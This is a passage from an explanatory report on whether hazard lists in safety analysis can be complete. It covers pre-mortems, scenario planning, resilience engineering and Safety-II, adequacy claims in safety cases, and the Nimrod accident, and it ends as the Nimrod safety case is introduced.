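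In a demonstration, not an actual safety assessment, the probability of exceeding the reference radiation dose came out between 0.03% and 99%. A different way of choosing the simulations gave 3.3% to 86%. Both ranges are too wide to show whether exceeding the dose is likely. The test at least makes it obvious that the work is unfinished, which a list of plausible scenarios might not.

Under this test, the size of a tolerable omission depends on how close the estimated risk is to the limit, whereas the Lewis group used a fixed factor of two. Omissions that would raise the estimate tenfold may not matter if it is a thousandth of the limit, but even a 10% increase matters if the estimate is just below the limit.

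But the calculated range covers only factors that somebody has included in the network. Tosoni and colleagues accept that some important factors may be unknown unknowns, highly unlikely to enter the list at any stage, and their review concentrates on building scenarios from factors already identified. A large margin between the calculated risk and the limit offers some protection against missing factors. If the highest calculated risk is 1 in 1,000,000 and the limit is 1 in 10,000, the missing factors would have to contribute 99 times as much risk as all the listed ones to reach the limit. Experts may reasonably doubt that they contribute that much, but that doubt is again a judgment about the catch-all category.

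### Assigning a probability to the unimagined

To use Bayes' theorem, an analyst has to know how probable the evidence would be if a hypothesis were true. She can work this out for the hypothesis that a relief valve sticks once in 100 years. For the hypothesis that a hazard is missing from the list, the answer depends on how often that hazard causes accidents. A hazard that causes an accident every ten plant-years would almost certainly have caused one within 500 plant-years, whereas one that causes an accident every 100,000 plant-years would have a 99.5% chance of causing none in that time. The philosopher Wesley Salmon raised the same difficulty for scientific theories in 1990. He argued that we would have to predict the future course of science to say how probable some evidence is if the true theory is one that nobody has thought of.

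Kaplan and Garrick avoid part of this problem by estimating the rate of unlisted accidents instead of trying to identify them. For any given rate, an analyst can calculate the chance of a record with no such accidents. The remaining difficulty is choosing prior probabilities for the different rates. Analysts choose differently, which is why one gets a bound of 0.006 and another gets 0.002.

Theories of *growing awareness* describe how a rational person should revise her beliefs when she discovers a new possibility. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed "reverse Bayesianism", a rule under which the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. Suppose an analyst thinks the next injury at the pressure tank will come from excess pressure (60%) or a leak (40%). Then she learns that a fitter sometimes works inside the tank, and she gives a 20% probability to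 the next injury coming from that work. Under the rule, the other two probabilities fall to 48% and 32%, so their ratio is still three to two.

The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson argue that this rule does not always hold, because discovering a new possibility can also give evidence about the old ones. If fitters work on the tank, they probably loosen pipe joints too, and the analyst should now think leaks more likely relative to excess pressure. A defender of the rule could say that the analyst should first make room for the fitter and then update on the loosened joints in the ordinary way. But she may have no way to separate the two steps, since she never had an opinion about joints before she knew about fitters.

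Reverse Bayesianism applies after a discovery, so an analyst can't use it to decide how much probability to reserve beforehand. In a 2017 paper, Karni and Vierø extend their theory to people who suspect they are unaware of something. They infer from such a person's choices how likely she thinks an unknown consequence is to appear and how good or bad she expects it to be. For example, an engineer who pays for a thicker tank wall than any listed hazard requires may be guarding against hazards she can't name. The second estimate supplies the consequence missing from Kaplan and Garrick's catch-all, but both estimates reflect the engineer's caution rather than the tank's actual risk. How much weight they deserve depends on her reasons for being cautious, such as how often engineers have had to add hazards to the lists for similar tanks.

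## Pre-mortems and scenario methods for finding unforeseen failures

An estimate of the risk from unlisted hazards may persuade an engineer to build a thicker wall, but somebody has to think of those hazards before she can address them individually. People can overlook even causes they know well, as the car mechanics did with the shortened fault tree. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence*, hospitality managers made a similar mistake in a 1988 experiment by Dubé-Rioux and Russo. The article concludes that people overlook causes that aren't in front of them. If so, techniques that prompt people to recall more causes should make hazard lists longer, and perhaps better.

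### The pre-mortem

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the best-known of these techniques, the pre-mortem, for project teams. A post-mortem comes after the patient has died, and a pre-mortem comes while the team can still change the plan. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes the steps:

1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
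3. For a few minutes, each person writes down every reason for the failure they can think of, especially reasons they would normally keep quiet about for fear of being impolitic.
4. The leader asks each person in turn, starting with the project manager, to read out one reason, and continues until the team has recorded them all.
5. The project manager later goes through the list, looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

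In a pre-mortem, people assume the plan has failed and explain why, rather than saying what might go wrong as they would in an ordinary review. This lets them name a weakness without first arguing that the plan is bad.

For the pressure tank, the leader could announce that it has burst, but people would then look only for causes of a rupture. If she announces that the tank has badly injured someone, they might also think of the fitter.

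In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software to help the military plan air campaigns. A man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the pre-mortem that one algorithm would take hours on the laptops used in the field. The developers had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. The problem and its solution were both unknown knowns, since people on the project already had the information. A pre-mortem might also have helped the junior engineer who kept quiet about the distracted pilot. But Klein chose his own success stories, and they don't show how often a pre-mortem produces nothing useful.

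Contractors at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility, began using pre-mortems soon after Klein's article appeared. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 paper by an association of US Department of Energy contractors, describes their version. Participants must write in silence, because the most vocal people tend to dominate ordinary brainstorming. The contractors also recommend inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project.

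### Thirty per cent more of what?

Klein supports the method with a single 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He says they found that *prospective hindsight*, imagining that an event has already occurred, makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that the 30% refers to the number of reasons people gave, and that the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were. Someone who would have given ten reasons gives thirteen, and the extra three might include the one that matters or might be far-fetched. To measure whether people identify reasons correctly, researchers would have to know what caused the outcome.

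It's also unclear from this figure why prospective hindsight works. As Collins describes the comparison, one instruction was to imagine that an event had certainly happened, and the other was to consider that it might happen. These differ in two ways, which a researcher could separate with four instructions:

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Past** | The project has failed. Why? | The project is over and you haven't heard the result. Why might it have failed? |
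| **Future** | The project is going to fail. Why? | The project may fail. Why might it? |

A difference between the top left and the bottom right could come from looking back, from certainty or from both. Certainty seems the more likely explanation, because someone who hears that a project *may* fail can decide that it probably won't and stop thinking about it. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, who tested the pre-mortem in 2010, also attributed its effect on confidence to certainty, together with the focus on reasons for failure. If they are right, a leader could say that the project is going to fail instead of that it has failed and get the same benefit, but would lose much of it by saying "suppose something went wrong".

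### Less confidence in the plan

Several experiments measured how confident people were in a plan, which is easier to measure than whether they had found its real weaknesses. In the 2010 test, as Collins summarises it, 178 university students each used one of five procedures to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The pre-mortem reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

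Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, asked 53 students to evaluate a university's plan to respond to a possible security breach by giving everyone five days to change their email password. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and others did an unrelated task. Only the students who imagined failure differed from those who did the unrelated task, and their confidence fell. In a second experiment, 43 students did a pre-mortem either in groups or alone. Both sets lost about as much confidence, though a sample that small could easily miss a modest difference.

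Lower confidence is an improvement if people were overconfident before, as planners often are. But a pre-mortem would presumably also lower confidence in a good plan. The recovery in the students' confidence after they proposed solutions is just as hard to interpret, because it was justified only if the solutions would have worked.

Doubt also has to lead to action. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which a total of 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing were less confident, especially compared with those who imagined succeeding, but they were no more likely to do anything to improve their results, such as research or revising a prediction. They also blamed more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. The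 participants were thinking about their own individual performance, so engineers working in a team may behave differently. If they don't, a pre-mortem on the pressure tank might list storms and careless contractors but omit the designers' own mistake, the missing relief valve.

In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) came closer to normal working conditions by having ten teams of game developers do pre-mortems early in a year-long project. The teams named an average of 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. One of the main reasons was that the game was too complex, for instance because it had too many levels, yet few teams revised their plans to make it simpler. In a safety case, finding a hazard and doing nothing about it would count towards completeness without making anyone safer.

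### Finding the failures that happen

The most important question is whether a pre-mortem finds more of the failures that later occur. *How to Catch a Black Swan* (Gallop and colleagues, 2016) came closest to testing this by using a real project whose problems were already on record. According to Collins, the researchers divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. All the teams received the same plan to add a proximity fuse, which detonates near a target, to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. They had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

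A panel of senior academics then scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. Pre-mortem teams found significantly more risks that the panel considered both creative and plausible. They were also better at identifying the project's "black swans", potentially catastrophic problems that people on the original project had missed.

This is much better evidence than a count of reasons, because the panel could check the teams' answers against real events. But 101 people in teams of that size make only 17 to 25 teams, and they all analysed the same project. In his dissertation, Gallop reports that the pre-mortem was superior in "three of the hypothesis tests", which suggests it was not superior in all of them. The study also compared the pre-mortem with brainstorming, not with HAZOP or STPA, so it doesn't show that a pre-mortem adds anything to a systematic hazard analysis.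 A "black swan" that a team can think of in 45 minutes was a knowable risk that the original project had overlooked.

The Savannah River contractors have the most field data. They identified 1,232 risks in 39 pre-mortems, an average of 32 per session, ranging from 11 to 60. A session took about three hours, including time to decide how to handle each risk. EFCOG calls the method far more efficient than other techniques, but the paper gives no figures for how many risks those techniques would have found in the same time.

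After a pre-mortem, project teams normally reviewed each activity separately (design, construction, testing and so on) with the help of guide lists. Of the 425 risks on the projects' final registers, 313 (74%) came from the pre-mortem and the other 112 from these later reviews. About 19% of the pre-mortem risks were rated high or classed as force majeure (events beyond anyone's control), and EFCOG reports essentially the same proportions among the later ones, which implies that the pre-mortems missed about 20 major risks. The 74% is a share only of the risks people listed, and the paper does not report how many of those led to trouble. A contractor could find out by keeping the original lists until the projects finish and comparing them with what went wrong.

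### Causing the failure on purpose

In *anticipatory failure determination*, analysts ask how they could make a system fail, rather than why it failed. Boris Zlotin, Alla Zusman and colleagues developed it from TRIZ, a Soviet method of systematic invention, and worked with Stan Kaplan to apply it to risk analysis. The analysts choose a failure and try to invent a way to produce it, using only what is already in the system or near it. Then they ask whether the same conditions could arise by accident, and how to prevent them.

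Suppose the task is to burst the pressure tank without touching the pump. A saboteur might fill the tank to the top with liquid, shut the pipes at both ends and light a fire underneath. The liquid expands as it warms, and with no room left it can burst the tank. A nearby fire or even strong sunshine could do the same by accident if someone had shut off a full tank for maintenance. Neither the five cut sets nor the twelve-cell grid includes this cause, because the pump isn't running and nobody has given a wrong command.

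The question resembles one a security engineer would ask, but the saboteur is imaginary, and most of the resulting measures protect against accidents. Engineers may also find it easier to think of clever ways to break a machine than to admit that their own might break. That is a reason to try the method, but only a comparison like Gallop's could show whether it finds more hazards.

### Planning for several futures

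*Scenario planning* starts from changes in the outside world and works forward to their effects on a plan, whereas a pre-mortem starts from a failure and works back to its causes. Pierre Wack and his colleagues popularized scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s. A scenario in this sense is a whole possible future, which need not end in a loss. Planners list the outside forces that could affect a decision, pick those that are both important and uncertain, and combine them into a few contrasting stories. They then check how the plan would do in each story, without trying to predict which will come true.

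MIT Sloan Management Review describes a manufacturer that could have benefited from such an exercise. Its marketing staff confidently predicted sales of 23 to 35 units a day, and the company designed a highly automated factory for that narrow range. A worldwide recession then pushed sales well below 23, and the factory lost enormous sums. Planners could have asked how the factory would perform in a recession without foreseeing that particular one.

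For the tank, two uncertainties might be what it will contain in ten years and who will maintain it. If it could hold water or solvent, and either the owner's staff or outside contractors could maintain it, there are four possible futures. In the worst, a contractor who believes the tank holds water opens it and breathes in solvent vapour. Nothing in the STPA grid prompted an analyst to consider a change of contents, so scenario planning can fill a gap here. But the four futures differ only in the two uncertainties that somebody chose. Adding a third, such as whether a housing estate is built next door, would double the number to eight, and planners usually keep to three or four because people can't plan for dozens.

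### Scenarios from a computer

In a 2019 exchange on a safety engineers' mailing list, Ladkin quoted R. G. Newbury's complaint that experts lack the imagination to see beyond what they have already considered. Newbury wanted to tell many people who do the work every day that a certain part had just failed, and ask what would happen next. Morgan (2019), in *"Lack of Imagination" greatest problem with hazard analysis*, preferred to rely less on people. Programmers have long tested compilers by fuzzing, which means feeding them convoluted programs that a human tester would probably never think of. Morgan proposed modelling a system's surroundings and generating unlikely situations in the same way.

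For the pressure tank, this would soon find the pump that is too strong for the timer, but it would miss the fitter unless the model included people.

A language model can describe more kinds of failure than a simulation can, and its suggestions aren't limited by a fear of offending the project manager. It can play a pre-mortem participant or an imaginary saboteur, or write four possible futures. It is probably most useful for unknown knowns, such as the earlier vapour cloud explosions that the Buncefield analysts didn't consider, because it has learned from far more accident reports than a project team will read. Trials of threat-modelling tools support this only in part, because finding known flaws in test applications doesn't show that a tool can foresee a failure nobody has described. A team that uses a language model should probably write its own lists first, for the same reason that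 the Savannah River contractors forbid talking. If everyone starts from the model's suggestions, they may all overlook the same failures.

### When the ideas run out

The Savannah River contractors end the silent writing when fewer than a fifth of the team are writing at the same time, which usually takes no more than 20 minutes. This is a sensible way to run a meeting, but it measures only whether people have run out of ideas. The later reviews still added 112 risks. EFCOG suggests that the project teams were better informed by then, or that the guide lists gave them more focus, and another ten minutes of silent writing would not have given them either advantage. A language model is even less help in deciding when to stop looking, because it will keep producing reasons for failure as long as someone asks.

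The written lists are better evidence if the leader collects them before people read them out. Suppose eight people write 80 reasons in all, and 24 of these appear on only one person's list. By the Good–Turing estimate, the next reason from a similar person has about a 30% chance of being new, so it would be worth inviting more people. If only two of the 80 appeared on only one list, more people of the same kind would add little, but someone with a different job, such as a fitter, might still add a good deal if the group didn't include one.

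## Resilience engineering and Safety-II

However many possible causes of failure a team lists, the people who run the plant may face something that isn't on the list. *Resilience engineering*, which developed in the 2000s, is the study of how people and organisations cope when that happens. Its supporters don't expect anyone to produce a complete list for a system like a hospital, so they look for ways to keep unlisted events from causing losses.

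### Safety-I and Safety-II

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), a white paper on health care, contrasts two definitions of safety. Under *Safety-I*, a system is safe if as few things as possible go wrong, so people look for failures, or risks that could lead to them, and then remove the causes or add barriers. Under *Safety-II*, safety is the ability to function as required under varying conditions, so that as many things as possible go right.

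If a procedure fails once in 10,000 times, investigators mostly study the one failure rather than the 9,999 successes. Hollnagel and colleagues argue that successes and failures both come from people constantly adjusting their work to the conditions. A doctor in a crowded emergency department can't read and apply fifty pages of guidance for every patient with a headache, so she takes shortcuts, which usually help and occasionally do harm. "Work as done" therefore differs from the "work as imagined" in the guidance.

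Studying work that goes well can reveal hazards to add to a list. Suppose the pressure switch on the tank sometimes sticks, and an experienced operator has learned to open the outlet valve when he hears the pump labouring. Nothing bursts, so nobody files a report. Someone who watched him on an ordinary day would discover that the switch is unreliable and that the tank's protection depends partly on his hearing. Otherwise, the company might not find out until he is on holiday.

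Hollnagel and colleagues say that Safety-I assumes designers have foreseen every contingency. They consider this assumption reasonable for the 1970s but not for a modern hospital, which changes before anyone can finish describing it. Their view of the 1970s is doubtful for the nuclear industry, where the Lewis group and the *Fault Tree Handbook* had both rejected claims of completeness by 1981. Hollnagel and colleagues recommend combining Safety-I with Safety-II rather than abandoning it.

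### Four abilities

Hollnagel breaks resilience down into four abilities, or "potentials", which *The resilient potential behaviours in an Internal Medicine Department* applies to a hospital:

- *Respond*: deal with what happens, promptly and effectively.
- *Monitor*: notice changes in the work or its conditions that could affect it.
- *Learn*: draw lessons from experience, including successes.
- *Anticipate*: prepare for developments further ahead.

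Researchers assess these abilities with the Resilience Assessment Grid. Safi, Thude and colleagues (2022) note in *The application of resilience assessment grid in healthcare* that the grid is increasingly popular but its usefulness remains unclear.

David Woods, another founder of the field, mainly studies what happens when events exceed the plan. Surfing Complexity's *Dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) explains his term *graceful extensibility* as a system's ability to change itself to deal with a new kind of trouble. Its opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse at the limit of what the system can handle. Suppose a hospital with 20 intensive-care beds receives 30 critically injured people. A brittle hospital loses control at the twenty-first patient. A more extensible one postpones operations, turns recovery rooms into intensive care and calls in staff, so care gets worse gradually.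 To do this, it needs rooms it can convert and people who know how to work in them.

### A landing without hydraulics

On 19 July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa. The debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots could no longer move the surfaces that steer the plane. The manufacturer had thought the loss of all three systems so unlikely that the crew had no procedure for it.

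The pilots found they could roughly steer the aircraft by giving one wing engine more power than the other. Dennis Fitch, a United flight instructor travelling as a passenger, came forward and worked the throttles while Captain Al Haynes and his crew planned the landing. About 44 minutes after the engine failed, the aircraft hit the runway at Sioux City and broke up. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived. US investigators concluded that a safe landing had been virtually impossible, and credited the teamwork training that United had been giving its crews for about a decade.

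Several organisations had paid for the resources that saved those people, and none had bought them for a failure of this kind:

| Resource | Who had paid | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A crew trained to share information and ideas | United | Avoiding ordinary mistakes in the cockpit |
| Fitch's knowledge of the DC-10 | United | Training other pilots |
| Throttles that worked without hydraulics | The manufacturer and its customers | Controlling engine power |
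| Rescuers who had rehearsed an airliner crash in 1987 | Local emergency services | General disaster planning |
| Some 285 Air National Guard members on duty at the airport | Taxpayers | Military training |

Luck also helped, since Fitch could have taken another flight. But without the training and equipment, the crew would have had much less to improvise with. Woods (2019) calls such resources "preparatory investments". They are easy to cut because they cost money every day and may not be needed for years.

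*Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) describes how hospitals move complex procedures to outpatient units to save money, though these units may have less emergency equipment and be far from the hospital's crisis teams. Individual skill can't fully make up for such cuts. In *Resilient nursing in ICU*, intensive-care nurses treating patients with drug-resistant infections had to balance urgent treatment against strict infection rules, often without enough space or resources. How well they coped depended on their skills, but also on their colleagues and the support around them.

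Leveson, drawing on Jens Rasmussen, gives three conditions a design must meet before people can cope. They must be able to tell that something is wrong, get accurate information about the state of the system in time to use it, and have some way to intervene. The DC-10 met all three, though only just. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant did not after the tsunami of 2011. Water flooded electrical equipment in the basement, and the operators lost their instruments and their means of control. The reactors had already shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the operators couldn't keep the fuel cool. Leveson writes incorrectly that they were unable to shut down the nuclear reaction. Her main point still stands, because highly trained people could do little with the equipment they had left.

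### Do resilience programmes reduce accidents?

Researchers have mostly measured resilience itself, and they don't agree on how. The preprint *Healthcare Organizational Resilience* (Inusah, Pasha and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health care organisations, 31 of them about COVID-19 or other pandemic conditions. Some measured resilience directly, while others inferred it from interviews, expert ratings or how well services held up. The reviewers found that studies often confuse the causes of resilience with resilience itself and with its results. If a questionnaire counts good leadership as part of resilience, for example, it can't also show that good leadership makes an organisation resilient.

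*Enhancing organizational resilience of emergency medical services through a designated intervention program*, also from 2026, tested a 70-hour programme in an Israeli ambulance service during a prolonged conflict. Resilience improved after the programme and was higher still six months later. Paramedics started with the lowest scores and gained the most, although groups with unusually low scores often improve somewhat without any intervention. The study's three hypotheses all concerned resilience and its predictors, so confirming them doesn't show that the crews harmed fewer patients.

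In the 2025 study *A Safety-II approach to learn from practice variation in the diagnostic process*, researchers observed how emergency department staff differed in their everyday diagnostic work, picked out the best practices and helped introduce them. Staff readily adopted the changes, and other specialties copied some of them. This shows that people can use Safety-II to make specific improvements, but adoption doesn't establish that fewer diagnoses were missed.

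The best evidence of less harm comes from a small project covered in *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare* (Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025). The review screened 5,298 records and found 22 articles describing 16 tools, five of them untested. Most studies examined whether a tool gave insight into real work or improved staff wellbeing, and few examined patient outcomes. In the small project, "Save of the month", staff of a British acute medical unit discussed a case that had gone well and tried to make the reasons for its success more common. Cardiac arrests reportedly fell by more than half, but the review gives the earlier rate per 100 and the later one per 1,000, presumably by mistake, so the exact size of the fall is unclear. A before-and-after comparison in one unit also can't rule out other causes.

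Another project used positive feedback to encourage good prescribing in a British children's intensive-care unit, and antibiotic use fell by 6.5%. This reduction may well benefit patients, but it isn't a count of harm either. So there is some evidence that Safety-II changes how people work, but very little that it reduces accidents.

### The critics

In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Cooper (2020) groups Safety-II with similar workplace safety movements as the "New View". He finds no peer-reviewed evidence that any of their propositions are valid, or that the movements reduce incidents or injuries. He also complains that they have no practical methods of their own and rely on Safety-I methods to solve actual problems.

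The complaint about methods is too strong for health care, where Birkeli and colleagues found 16 tools. Hollnagel has also described Safety-II as a new perspective rather than a new practice, which is consistent with borrowing older methods, although the new perspective still has to improve something.

A defender could answer the complaint about evidence by saying that serious accidents are too rare to judge a programme by. A company that averages two a year will have one or none in about 41% of years by chance, so one good year after a new programme proves little. The HAZOP studies described earlier also counted hazards found rather than accidents prevented. This defence is fair for airlines or chemical plants but much weaker for hospitals, where by Birkeli and colleagues' figures between 3% and 16% of patients are harmed by their care. Researchers there could measure harm in a few large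 trials.

Nancy Leveson, who edited an early book on resilience engineering with Hollnagel and Woods, makes a more basic criticism. In *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020), she writes that she doesn't recognise Hollnagel's Safety-I from her 40 years in safety engineering. In her 2026 paper, she argues that engineers have always tried to prevent accidents rather than wait for them, and that they keep people in systems because people are flexible. Her alternative, which she calls "Safety-III", is based on systems theory and has engineers design the whole system, including its management, to control hazards and let people respond to the unexpected.

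Leveson is right that hazard analysis is not reactive. But Hollnagel and colleagues explicitly include identifying hazards in advance under Safety-I, so she is partly attacking a cruder version of Safety-I than theirs. Lawton (2018), in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, argues that safety management in health care hasn't always followed the systems thinking behind Safety-I. If so, the two accounts could be reconciled, since Hollnagel could be right about many hospitals and Leveson about good engineering.

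Leveson also objects that "going right" is too vague to define safety. A chemical plant can meet its production quota and poison a river on the same day. Hollnagel and colleagues could reply that poisoning a river is not an "acceptable outcome", but then they would need to specify which outcomes are unacceptable, which means producing a list of losses.

Her strongest objection is that people can learn the wrong lesson from success. If they skip a step and nothing happens, they conclude that skipping it is safe. The Buncefield depot ran for over three months with a gauge that sometimes stuck, and each uneventful delivery could have suggested that the staff had the problem under control. Safety-II is useful here only if observers ask why the work went well and how close it came to going badly.

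### Can "we will cope" replace a complete list?

Someone who relies on resilience could replace the completeness claim in the tank's safety argument with the premise that people will deal with any unlisted hazard before it causes a loss. Taken literally, that premise is no easier to justify, because a rusted tank may burst before anyone can act, and solvent vapour may overcome a fitter before he knows anything is wrong.

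A more modest premise is that people will cope with *most* unlisted hazards. In the *Fault Tree Handbook*'s example of duplicated protection, the omitted events were about a hundred times as probable as the listed ones. If staff stopped nine out of ten omitted events from causing a loss, that would be a large improvement, but the omitted risk would still be about ten times the listed risk.

A plant could estimate how often its staff fail to handle events missing from its hazard list by recording each such event and whether it caused a loss. After 30 such events without a loss, it could say with 95% confidence that its staff fail less than about 10% of the time. This assumes that future surprises resemble past ones, which is least likely for the worst of them.

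The claim also needs a list of what people depend on to cope. For the tank, the operator needs a gauge he can trust, a valve that opens without electricity and enough time to reach it. This list can be much shorter than a list of hazards, because it doesn't matter whether a flood, a fire or a mistake cuts off the power. This approach resembles assuming breach in computer security. But engineers still need hazard analysis to find events that would take away several items on the list at once, as the tsunami did at Fukushima.

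A safety case can use resilience if the claim is specific enough to test, such as "If the site loses all outside power, for whatever reason, the night shift can keep the reactor cool for 24 hours." "Our staff are resilient" is too vague. The operator can test much of the specific claim in an unannounced drill. The drill should take place on a normal night with the usual number of staff, because people who are already working around a broken gauge have less attention for a new problem.

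## Adequacy, sufficiency and other weaker claims in safety cases

A drill can test directly whether the night shift can keep a reactor cool without outside power, but most of a safety case depends on a list of hazards, so the case has to state how good that list is. Safety cases rarely describe the list as complete. They usually describe it as "adequate" or "sufficient", which means little unless they also state what it is adequate for. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.200, for example, addresses whether a risk assessment is "sufficient to provide confidence in the results" for regulatory decisions about reactors. An assessment might be good enough for deciding how often to test a pump but not for deciding whether to build a reactor near a city.

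### Five claims about one tank

People who call a hazard analysis adequate usually mean one of five more definite claims. Here they are for the pressure tank, roughly from strongest to weakest:

| Claim | What would refute it | What it lets the analysts omit |
|---|---|---|
| The list contains every hazard within a stated scope, such as ruptures caused by the six named components | A sixth minimal cut set | Anything outside the scope, such as wiring faults or the fitter |
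| The list contains every significant contributor to the risk of injury | Omitted hazards that together add more than a stated share of the risk | Small risks |
| The list contains every reasonably foreseeable hazard | Evidence that a competent person would have thought of a missing one | Hazards that nobody could reasonably have foreseen |
| The design controls every identified hazard | A listed hazard without a working control | Everything that is not on the list |
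| A competent team applied HAZOP properly | Evidence that the team skipped steps or lacked expertise | Whatever a proper HAZOP misses |

The order is only rough, because a claim about everything within a scope is weak if the scope is narrow. The five cut sets cover every rupture caused by the six components but leave out the fitter. A team that claims to have found every significant contributor to injury probably has to include him.

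Of the last two claims, one is about the controls and the other is about how the team worked. Neither is about how much the list contains, so a missing hazard doesn't refute them.

### Gaps that analysts know about

The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains how to support a claim about significant contributors. It divides completeness uncertainty into known and unknown gaps. A gap is known if, for example, a plant has no earthquake analysis, or the analysts left out fires started by earthquakes because they thought the risk negligible. Analysts also typically omit the effects of ageing and of how an organisation runs its plant, because they don't agree on how to model them.

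Analysts can extend the analysis to close a known gap, or they can do a *bounding analysis*, a deliberately pessimistic calculation that shows the missing item can't matter much. Suppose the calculated chance that the tank bursts is 1 in 1,000 per year, and an earthquake strong enough to damage it happens once in 100,000 years. Even if every such earthquake burst the tank, earthquakes would add only 1% to the risk, so the analysts can leave them out.

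A bounding analysis can also show that an omission is unacceptable. Suppose fitters open the tank ten times a year, and the analysts assume that one time in a hundred it is still under pressure and injures someone. That would be one injury every ten years, a hundred times the calculated rate of ruptures. The assumption may be far too pessimistic, but the analysts have to study maintenance properly before they can claim to have covered every significant contributor.

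Drouin and colleagues say this approach works only for gaps that analysts know about. For unknown gaps, they refer to other methods, such as safety margins, and recommend monitoring the plant and correcting problems as they appear. A tank wall that can bear twice the pump's maximum pressure gives some protection against unlisted causes of rupture, but it doesn't protect a fitter who opens the tank at normal pressure. So the claim about significant contributors depends partly on calculation and partly on a judgment that the margins are in the right places.

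### What people could reasonably have foreseen

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to identify known and foreseeable hazards, in normal use and when something is faulty. They must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the manufacturer did not intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour. If the same rule applied to the tank, its makers would have to list H3, pressure in a tank that people believe is empty, because somebody will eventually open a tank without checking the gauge, even if the manual tells them to check it.

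Whether an event is foreseeable depends partly on how it is described. Jones (2023), in *Chasing the Black Swan*, recounts the plot of a film in which a bird disables one of an aircraft's engines. The jolt spills the captain's coffee, which leaks into an equipment box and knocks out the other engine. He lands on a beach and hits a pier that a contractor should have removed the week before. Nobody could be expected to foresee that whole sequence, even though it is easy to foresee that a drink might spill on electronics. A claim to have listed every foreseeable hazard is therefore easier to defend if the entries are broad, such as "liquid gets into the equipment". Foreseeability also depends on whose foresight counts, as in the dispute over whether Buncefield was a black swan.

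### A systematic method and an unfinished list

ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, judged a Hitachi-GE reactor design suitable for construction as far as internal hazards were concerned, subject to later permits. It did so partly because hazard identification had been "systematic". It also challenged the company repeatedly and got improvements to the safety case, so it did not rely on the method alone.

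In an early assessment of Rolls-Royce's small modular reactor, ONR wrote that the approach to identifying initiating events "appears systematic, auditable, and comprehensive", but noted that the company had not yet identified all the potential initiating faults. These statements are compatible because an approach can be comprehensive before the company has finished applying it.

Taylor's early HAZOP of the distillation unit missed most of the significant hazards, yet his team could have truthfully claimed that competent people had applied a recognised method. To justify a claim about how complete the list of hazards is, an engineer also needs evidence of how much the method tends to miss in similar circumstances.

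### From "all identified hazards" to "all hazards"

British defence projects keep a *hazard log*. According to the Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log*, the log shows how people evaluated each identified hazard, and either recommends further action or formally records that they accept the remaining risk. A well-kept log is good evidence for the first line of this argument:

1. The design controls every identified hazard.
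2. Therefore the design controls every hazard.

The argument that all hazards are controlled because all identified hazards are controlled leaves out a premise, the completeness claim that every hazard has been identified. Few engineers would defend the argument when it is written out like this, but it is easy to make by accident. An engineer can summarise a log of identified hazards as "all hazards are controlled", and the manager who authorises the system may read only the summary.

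The first line is also easier to satisfy when people search less. A team that lists only H1 and fits a relief valve can truthfully say that it has controlled every identified hazard. A more thorough team that discovers H3 a week before start-up can't say so until someone controls it, although its tank is no more dangerous than the first team's. If the regulator asks only about identified hazards, the first team gets its approval sooner.

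Inferring that the identified hazards are all the hazards can be reasonable if the conclusion is meant as probable. The safety case then needs an argument that the search would very likely have found any serious hazard, and readers can ask for the evidence, such as a second team's hazard list or findings from commissioning.

Even the claim that "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" may be false. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) repeats a warning from Tim Kelly of the University of York about diagrams that make this claim and refer the reader to the hazard log, where the position is less straightforward. Haddon-Cave, an English judge, had investigated the Nimrod accident, in which 14 people died.

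### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing everyone on board. JPT's *Risk management* describes the design problem. A duct carried hot air between the engines so that the crew could restart them in flight. It passed close to fuel pipes and ran through the bottom of a bay where leaked fuel could pool. The crew couldn't reach the fire, and the bay had no fire suppression system.

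Haddon-Cave published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes a safety case that BAE Systems (the manufacturer) and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team drew up between 2001 and 2005, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

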